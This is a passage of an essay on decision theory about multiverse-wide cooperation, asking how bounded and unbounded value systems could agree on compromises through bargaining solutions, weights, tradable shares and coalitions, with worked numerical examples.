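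Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed that under the usual Pareto condition, each function in the compromise's set must be a weighted sum of functions from the parties' sets. But the compromise may discard some combinations of the parties' functions, and so ignore doubts that all the parties share. Kurata and Nakamura add a second condition: if no party finds P at least as good as Q, the compromise mustn't either. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every way of taking one function from each party, the compromise's set contains a weighted sum of those functions (up to an added constant). The weights can differ from one combination to the next. Some can be zero, so the condition alone doesn't guarantee that every party has influence, as is also true of Harsanyi's theorem. The proof assumes that all the parties' functions rank some pair of outcomes in the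 same order.

As it stands, the theorem excludes lexical parties, because it requires finitely many outcomes and compact sets of real-valued functions. But it allows a party that comes close, whose set contains every function a + εb with ε from 0 to one in a million. However many headaches an option prevents, this party never finds it at least as good as an option with a lower risk of torture, because the function with ε = 0 always ranks it lower. But the party doesn't always accept more headaches in exchange for a lower risk of torture. If a policy raises the torture-free share by 0.001, the party prefers it when it causes fewer than 1,000 extra headaches per universe, and can't compare the options when it causes more. Someone who finds torture incomparably worse than headaches, but hesitates to impose millions of headaches for a minute reduction in the risk of torture, may find that this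 describes their values better than the lexical pair does.

Pivato (2012), in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, shows when a family of utilities with values in ordered groups can represent incomplete preferences, including their intensity. Such a family can contain strictly lexical utilities, so a party can rank some goods infinitely above others and still be undecided between some options. McCarthy and colleagues' theorem also allows this combination.

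But an undecided party can prevent the compromise from ranking two options. Suppose the Riemann party strictly prefers P to Q and the near-lexical party can't compare them. Kurata and Nakamura's condition prevents the compromise from ranking Q at least as high as P. McCarthy and colleagues' condition for undecided parties prevents it from ranking P at least as high as Q. A compromise that satisfies both conditions must leave the options unranked, however strongly the Riemann party prefers P. The Riemann party may reasonably reject McCarthy and colleagues' condition and ask that undecided parties let the others choose.

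An agent still has to choose between two unranked options. Members of a group that can talk could vote or draw lots. Correlated agents in separate universes would need a rule that each can work out alone, and an incomplete ranking doesn't supply one. If the anti-torture agents take the missing ranking as permission to work against torture while the salvation agents keep to the exchange, the torture-free share rises by 0.11 and salvation becomes no more likely.

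## Whether unbounded parties can be admitted, and on what terms

Some trades between a bounded and an unbounded party are easy to arrange. Suppose the life-counters share control of a universe with a party that wants it to contain a library. One unit of resources supports one happy life or builds a tenth of the library, and once the library has its ten units, the second party wants nothing more. Its utility rises from 0 to 1 as the library nears completion. Nobody yet knows the size of the universe, which is equally likely to hold 10 units or 1,000,000. (The calculations below that carry no author's name are illustrative.)

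| Policy | Lives if small | Lives if large | Expected lives | Library party's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split everything evenly | 5 | 500,000 | 250,002.5 | 0.75 |
| Give the library ten units | 0 | 999,990 | 499,995 | 1 |
| Spend everything on lives | 10 | 1,000,000 | 500,005 | 0 |

Both parties prefer the second policy to the first. In a large universe, the library party gives up 499,990 units it has no use for, and in a small one it gets the five units it still needs. The life-counters gain 499,990 lives in a large universe and lose five in a small one.

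A weighted sum can produce this deal. Suppose the library party has a weight of 1 and the life-counters have a weight of λ per life. Each of the first ten units adds 0.1 to the sum if it goes to the library and λ if it supports a life. If λ is below 0.1, the library gets its ten units whatever the size of the universe, and the rest goes to lives. If λ is above 0.1, every unit goes to lives and the library party gets nothing. The parties don't need to agree on an exact weight, because every positive value below 0.1 gives the same result.

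Small chances of very large payoffs narrow that range. If the library's ten units could instead provide a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹² lives (a million lives in expectation), only a weight below one-millionth would still protect the library.

The deal doesn't require a largest possible universe. Suppose the universe holds 10 units with probability 1/2, 100 with probability 1/4, 1,000 with probability 1/8, and so on. The life-counters then have infinite expected utility under both the even split and the deal. But under the deal they lose five lives in the smallest universe and gain lives in every larger one, so Colyvan's method of comparing differences favours the deal. A weight below 0.1 also selects the deal for each size separately. This works as long as the agents' choice is not evidence about how big the universe is.

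### Trades over the size of the universe

Wei Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, describes a similar deal. Our universe seems to contain far fewer resources than some universes might. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, might reason that she should have agreed to trade influence in universes like ours for influence in much richer ones, and that she should now act as if she had. Dai concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept this argument.

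A life-counter who already knows that her universe is small gains nothing in it by keeping the deal. She would be honouring a promise that nobody made. Under Oesterheld's fixed weights for the cake machine, the agent who ends up with no cake has to do the same.

The deal is easier to defend if universes of both sizes exist. Suppose half of all universes are small and half are large, and each contains agents of both parties. Life-counters in small universes then help build libraries, and the library party's agents in large universes support lives. The figures in the table become averages per universe, and the extra lives that the life-counters gain actually exist.

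*Universes can specialize* (2026), a forum post, suggests that many universes might end up with such a division of labour. Each would mostly produce what it is best at, given what cooperating agents everywhere value. Some parties want only a small structure in each of many universes. If a tenth of universes are much better than the rest at producing most goods, the post suggests, the other nine tenths might mostly serve unusual preferences like these. The library party would benefit from that arrangement, and the life-counters would lose little.

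### Choosing the weight by bargaining

Almost any small weight works in the library case because one party is easily satisfied. When both parties always want more, the weight determines how much each gets, and they need some way to choose it. Treutlein favours a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The disagreement point is the set of utilities the parties would get without a compromise. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point, among outcomes in which nobody loses.

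The scales of the utility functions make no difference. Multiplying Alice's utility by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same outcome still comes first.

Treutlein applies the method to Alice and Bob, who have 15 units between them and get 10 and √10 without a compromise. In an efficient outcome, each spends the same amount, x, on Bob's values. Alice then gets 15 − 2x and Bob gets 2√(2x), so the product of their gains is

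(5 − 2x) × (2√(2x) − √10).

This is highest when x is about 1.85. Alice then spends 8.15 of her units on her own values, and Bob spends 3.15 of his units on Alice's values. Alice ends up with about 11.31 and Bob with about 3.84.

The weights follow from the gains, which are about 1.31 for Alice and 0.68 for Bob. A small change that lowers Alice's utility by a and raises Bob's by b changes the product of the gains by about 1.31b − 0.68a. No such change can increase the product when it is already at its maximum, so the same outcome also maximizes the sum of their utilities with weights of 0.68 for Alice and 1.31 for Bob. Bob's utility therefore counts about 1.92 times as much as Alice's.

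More generally, each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. In the library case, the life-counters gain 249,992.5 lives over the even split, and the library party gains 0.25. One life therefore gets a weight of about one-millionth, well inside the range that works.

Under the Nash solution, how much a party could conceivably have doesn't matter in itself. If Alice had a million units instead of ten, her gain would still be 5 − 2x, so Bob's relative weight would still be 1.92. Range normalization would change that weight drastically. The Nash solution also fixes the problem with the unused act b₂ in Treutlein's other example. With c₂ available, it selects b₁ and c₂ whether or not b₂ is included, and it gives player 1's utility twice the weight of player 2's.

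Once the parties have derived the weights, they can maximize the weighted sum, which satisfies both the basic and strict forms of ex ante Pareto. But fixed weights don't protect the bounded parties against unforeseen prizes. If each life counts for one-millionth as much as a complete library, the compromise would sacrifice the library for any gamble worth more than a million expected lives.

### Settling on a rule without talking

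Agents in separate universes can't bargain. Treutlein hopes that the Nash solution could serve as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. Oesterheld uses a game to show how much a Schelling point can help. Twenty people each receive a letter, and if exactly five reply, those five win a billion dollars each. When their situations are identical, the best they can do is each reply with probability 1/4, which gives about a 20 per cent chance of success. If the letters are numbered from 1 to 20 and everyone independently chooses the rule that numbers 1 to 5 should reply, success is certain.

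Part of Treutlein's case for the Nash solution is that it follows from a few plausible conditions:

- Nobody loses.
- No further change could help one party without harming another.
- Neither the scales of the utilities nor the order in which one lists the parties affects the result.
- If some parties keep what they have and the others renegotiate, the others end up with the same result as before.

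The Nash solution is also the outcome in models where parties take turns making offers and face a very small risk that talks will break down. Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on Google Scholar about it as about its main rival, though he admits that Nash's fame and early publication may explain some of this. He presents the whole argument as a judgement of psychological plausibility and offers no proof that distant agents would think the same way.

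The rival Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Alice would gain 5 if she got all the resources, and Bob would gain about 4.47 if he did. The largest fraction they can both get is 19 per cent, which leaves Alice with 10.96 and Bob with 4.02.

Treutlein objects to how the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats parties with several members. Suppose three players are dividing one unit of surplus, and two of them have the same utility function. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half of the surplus to the pair's shared values and half to the third player. The Nash solution gives the pair two thirds, because the product it maximizes includes their common gain twice. So the Nash solution gives life-counters more influence if they are common in the multiverse and everybody can estimate how common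 they are.

### When there is no best bargain

The Nash solution exists only if some attainable outcome has the highest product. Treutlein guarantees this by assuming that the set of attainable utilities is compact, but the life-counters may face an endless series of ever better options.

Suppose agents can divide one unit of effort between the Riemann hypothesis and happy lives. A share q of the effort produces a proof with probability q. The rest goes to a programme that creates k expected lives per unit of effort, and for every programme there is another with a higher k. If both parties get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is

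q × (1 − q) × k.

For any given programme, the product is highest when q is one half. But switching to a better programme always raises the product, so there is no maximum. The weight of a life at q = 1/2 is 1/k, which shrinks towards zero as the programmes improve. Agents who stop at different programmes would use different weights.

If a programme offers a St Petersburg game in happy lives, the product is infinite for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so spending 1 per cent of the effort on the proof ties with spending 99 per cent. If the life-counters already have infinite expected utility without a deal, nobody can calculate their gain from one.

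The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its ideal gain, so every ideal gain must be finite. If the life-counters' ideal gain is infinite, any finite number of lives is zero per cent of it, and the Riemann party would then get nothing either.

A party without a lower limit on its utility has a further problem. The disagreement point could be what happens when everyone simply pursues their own values, or it could include threats. Suppose two parties divide ten units that both value linearly. If each gets 0 without a deal, the product x × (10 − x) is highest when they take five units each. If the second party can threaten to push the first down to −10, the product becomes

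(x + 10) × (10 − x) = 100 − x²,

which is highest at x = 0. The first party gets nothing. When a party's possible losses have no limit, some conceivable threat is always bad enough to do this.

In *Acausal trade* (2017), a series of posts about agents who trade by predicting one another without causal contact, Stuart Armstrong says that extortion works only against utilities that someone elsewhere can lower. The life-counters would be safe if they counted only happy lives, but a party that counts miserable lives as losses could be extorted. Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't matter to a multiverse compromise, because nobody makes explicit threats, though he concedes it might matter for the same reasons bargaining does. For parties with unlimited losses, a disagreement point without threats seems to be a minimum condition of joining.

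### Shares instead of weights

In the example with the endless series of programmes, the weight of a life depended on the programme, but the best split of effort was always even. That suggests giving each party a fixed share of the resources and letting it spend that share as it likes.

Fixed shares limit what an unbounded party can do to the others. The life-counters can bet their half of a universe on a 10⁻²⁰ chance of an enormous prize, and the Riemann party still has its own half. The rule works without a common utility scale, even if someone's expected utility is infinite. Agents can also follow it without communicating, at least if each keeps what she controls.

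But if nobody trades, a division into fixed shares is the same as having no compromise. The even split in the first table is such a division, and both parties prefer the library deal. A rule that requires the even split therefore violates ex ante Pareto.

The parties could treat their shares as property and trade them. Suppose the universe is equally likely to have 10, 1,000 or 100,000 units, and the life-counters own half of it in each case. They would give up all 505 units they own in the two smaller cases for another 1 per cent of the largest, which is 1,000 units. Trades like this would concentrate the life-counters' influence in the largest universes and leave most of the smaller ones to parties with more modest aims. Although no party has to trade, the result can look as lopsided as domination by weight.

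*Universes can specialize* mentions deals that give a party more power in futures where the stakes are higher by its own values. It also considers a buyer who badly wants a particular small pattern to exist in a distant universe. An agent there can't charge what the pattern is worth to the buyer, because other agents in the same universe could make it for less, and competition drives the price down to the cost. Similarly, the library party would pay about ten units' worth for its library, even if it would have given up half a million.

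Shares also help when several parties have linear utilities. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three people own strawberry and vanilla cakes. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. Some ways of redistributing the cakes would make everyone better off. But maximizing a weighted sum gives all the cake of each flavour to whoever adds most to the sum by eating it. Since there are only two flavours, at least one person gets no cake, whatever the weights, unless there is an exact tie, in which case the sum doesn't determine who gets what. If there are many unbounded parties with linear utilities and only a few kinds of resource, most of them would get nothing from a weighted sum. With tradable shares, each would still have something to trade.

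A parliament distributes votes instead of resources. Bostrom and Ord have proposed one for moral uncertainty, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain before voting. In a compromise, parties would take the place of theories. A plain majority vote would give everything to a party with 51 per cent of the seats, so the bargaining has to protect minorities. Delegates could agree on the library deal if the parliament's decisions bound later parliaments. If the parliament could reconsider the deal after learning that the universe was small, the life-counters' delegates would have no reason to keep their side of it.

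Distant agents can't attend such a parliament, so each would have to imagine the debate and predict its outcome, which may depend on details such as who speaks first or what happens after a deadlock. Equal shares seem easier to arrive at than the result of an imagined debate, although the terms for trading those shares are no easier.

Ranking the parties in tiers removes the need for a weight. If the compromise serves the library party first and uses lives to break ties, the library gets its ten units and the life-counters get the rest, as in the deal. This ranking satisfies strict ex ante Pareto. But the life-counters get something only if the library party reaches a point where it has enough. Further work can presumably always make a proof of the Riemann hypothesis slightly more likely, so life-counters ranked below the Riemann party might never get anything. If the life-counters came first,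 the library party would get nothing in either universe. Each party has a reason to propose the order that favours it, so no order stands out to everyone.

### Leaving unbounded parties out

The bounded parties could also give the life-counters a weight of zero. This satisfies the basic form of ex ante Pareto but not the strict form. Any agent can adopt the rule without consulting anyone. But in the library case it brings back the even split, under which the library party loses 0.25 of its utility and the life-counters lose about 250,000 expected lives. A bounded party benefits from exclusion only if it would lose more from the unbounded party's gambles than it would gain from that party's cooperation.

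Oesterheld also warns that an agent who uses some trick to exclude others from her compromise gets evidence that agents elsewhere exclude her in other ways. He says the same about leaving out parties whose utilities are not sums over universes simply because they are inconvenient to include.

This holds even when the excluded party could never return the favour. In another of his games, people stand in a line without knowing their positions, and each can take $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can benefit the person who benefits them, but someone who gives has evidence that the person before her also gives, so giving is better if the correlation is strong enough. Similarly, the Riemann party may have reason to help life-counters who can do nothing for it, because its decision to help them is evidence that others who can help it will do so.

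Suppose that admitting the life-counters would leave the Riemann party 0.05 worse off, that the party gains 0.25 from the compromise as a whole, and that excluding them would raise its own chance of being excluded by r. Excluding them then benefits the party only if 0.25r is less than 0.05, so r must be below 20 percentage points.

The size of r depends on why the agent excludes the life-counters. If her rule is to exclude anyone inconvenient, other agents who follow it may exclude her. If her rule is to exclude any party that could outweigh all the others combined, agents who follow it have no reason to exclude a bounded party. Oesterheld's argument is therefore weaker here, but only if she is actually following the second rule.

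*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this kind of self-deception "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you follow. In its example, supporters of a value system whose priorities most others share adopt a crude rule of working on whatever benefits many parties at once. They expect everyone else to be equally crude, but they find the rule attractive because it favours them, and parties with unusual priorities don't share that reason. Life-counters who propose an unscaled sum, and bounded parties who propose range normalization, should suspect themselves of the same mistake.

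CLR also describes a milder kind of selectivity, in which agents cooperate mainly with the value systems they know best. This makes it more likely that agents with completely alien values will do the same, and CLR finds it reasonable and efficient. An agent taking this approach could leave out parties whose utilities she can't estimate, and accept that some of them will leave her out too.

### Coalitions that split off

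Instead of excluding the life-counters from the start, bounded parties could abandon a compromise that serves them badly. Treutlein calls a compromise stable if no group could make all its members better off by leaving. Consider three agents, one from each party, who can each do one of the following:

| Agent's party | Benefit to her own party | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann party | 0.1 | 0.4 for the library party, or 1,000 lives |
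| Library party | 0.1 | 0.4 for the Riemann party, or 1,000 lives |
| Life-counters | 100 lives | 0.3 for each bounded party |

If the two bounded parties cooperate only with each other, each gets 0.4, and the life-counters get 100 lives on their own. If all three cooperate, the life-counters' agent can help both bounded parties while the other two agents devote a share s of their effort to lives and the rest to each other. That produces 2,000 × s lives and gives each bounded party 0.3 + 0.4 × (1 − s).

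The life-counters do better than they would alone if s is above 5 per cent, and the bounded parties do better than they would as a pair if s is below 75 per cent. If the disagreement point is what each party gets alone, the Nash solution sets s at about 53 per cent, so no party has a reason to leave. The life-counters then get about 1,067 lives and each bounded party gets about 0.49.

The parties have to agree on the share s as well as the weight, because a weight alone can't specify this bargain. At exactly 0.0004 per life, the two agents are indifferent between lives and helping each other, so every value of s gives the same weighted sum. At a slightly lower weight, no lives are produced, and the life-counters would do better alone. At a slightly higher weight, all the effort goes to lives, and the bounded parties would withdraw because they get 0.3 each.

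The Nash solution isn't always stable. Treutlein proves that, if utilities add up across universes, some stable compromise exists as long as any group that leaves expects the remaining parties to choose, from the policies that are Pareto-optimal for them, the one that is worst for the group. If the remaining parties would instead go back to pursuing their own values separately, there may be no stable compromise. Cooperation between two parties can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Like the Nash solution, these results assume that attainable utilities are bounded.

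### Parties that are easy to trade with

Unboundedness is only one consideration in choosing partners, and it may even make trade simpler. Armstrong finds parties that add up a good across all places, as the life-counters do, particularly easy to trade with, because one can help them just by producing more of it. Adding up the good also makes uncertainty about the number of partners easier to handle. To the life-counters, a 50 per cent chance that two agents each create a million lives is worth exactly as much as one agent creating a million for certain. The two can differ a lot in value to a party with diminishing returns.

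Armstrong considers parties that care about averages almost impossible to trade with, since extra copies of what they value can make things worse. But his series sets infinite universes aside. A large enough background population makes average utilitarians' values add up across places, so in an infinite multiverse average utilitarians may be nearly as easy to help as parties that count lives.

The best partners have goals that don't compete. If one agent likes staples and another likes green objects, they can make green staples. Similarly, life-counters and the library party could fill the library with happy readers. Simple values also help because distant agents can work out what they are, and common values help because more agents can reciprocate. The goal of creating as many happy lives as possible may be both simple and common.

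Opposition between parties is a more serious obstacle. Someone who counts every life as a loss may have nothing to offer the life-counters except to stop preventing lives. Oesterheld suggests that when two sides with roughly equal resources disagree about an issue, neither should act on it, and he quotes Ord's proposal that opposing charities should fund a shared cause instead. If life-counters and their opponents followed this advice, neither would start St Petersburg games in happy lives, and the compromise would face fewer sums of the form ∞ − ∞.

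Armstrong also expects different agents to have different ideas of a fair deal. Those who accept the widest range of terms can join the largest trading networks, though they will probably gain less from each partner. A modest weight might therefore suit the life-counters better than it first appears, because a larger number of bounded parties could cooperate with them without losing out.

### If most correlated agents are allies

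All these terms assume that a party's decision to cooperate is evidence that parties with other values will cooperate too. DiGiovanni doubts that this evidence is strong enough to guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and thinks his objection probably extends to advanced superintelligences. He later wrote that his case "basically holds up". *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a similar argument and describes DiGiovanni's version as better.

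Treutlein's model gives a way to measure how much correlation a deal needs. When there are very many universes, an agent gains from a compromise if

(share of agents with other values) × (what each of them adds) > (share of agents with her values) × (what each of them gives up).

He argues that these shares can also reflect doubts about whether the agents are similar enough to cooperate. If every correlated agent has her values, the left-hand side is zero and no trade is possible.

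In Oesterheld's exchange between the suffering reducer and the art lover, each agent gives up 1 unit to provide 100, so the trade fails if one side has more than a hundred correlated allies for every correlated agent on the other. The limit is much higher in the library deal. If half the universes are small and half are large, each life-counting agent gives up 2.5 lives on average and each of the library party's agents adds 249,995, so the life-counters gain as long as they have fewer than about 100,000 correlated allies for each correlated agent of the library party.

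The gains from other trades shrink quickly. In one of Treutlein's examples, two parties have utilities that grow with the square root of their resources. As each party assigns a lower probability to the existence of agents of the other kind, the gains fall roughly with the square of that probability, so halving it leaves about a quarter of the gains. This happens because each party expects fewer partners and expects each partner to do less for it. With logarithmic utilities, the gains fall more slowly.

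The library party loses nothing by offering the deal, since it gives away only units it can't use. The life-counters give up five lives in each small universe, and they get nothing back if their decision is no evidence at all about what the library party's agents do in large universes.
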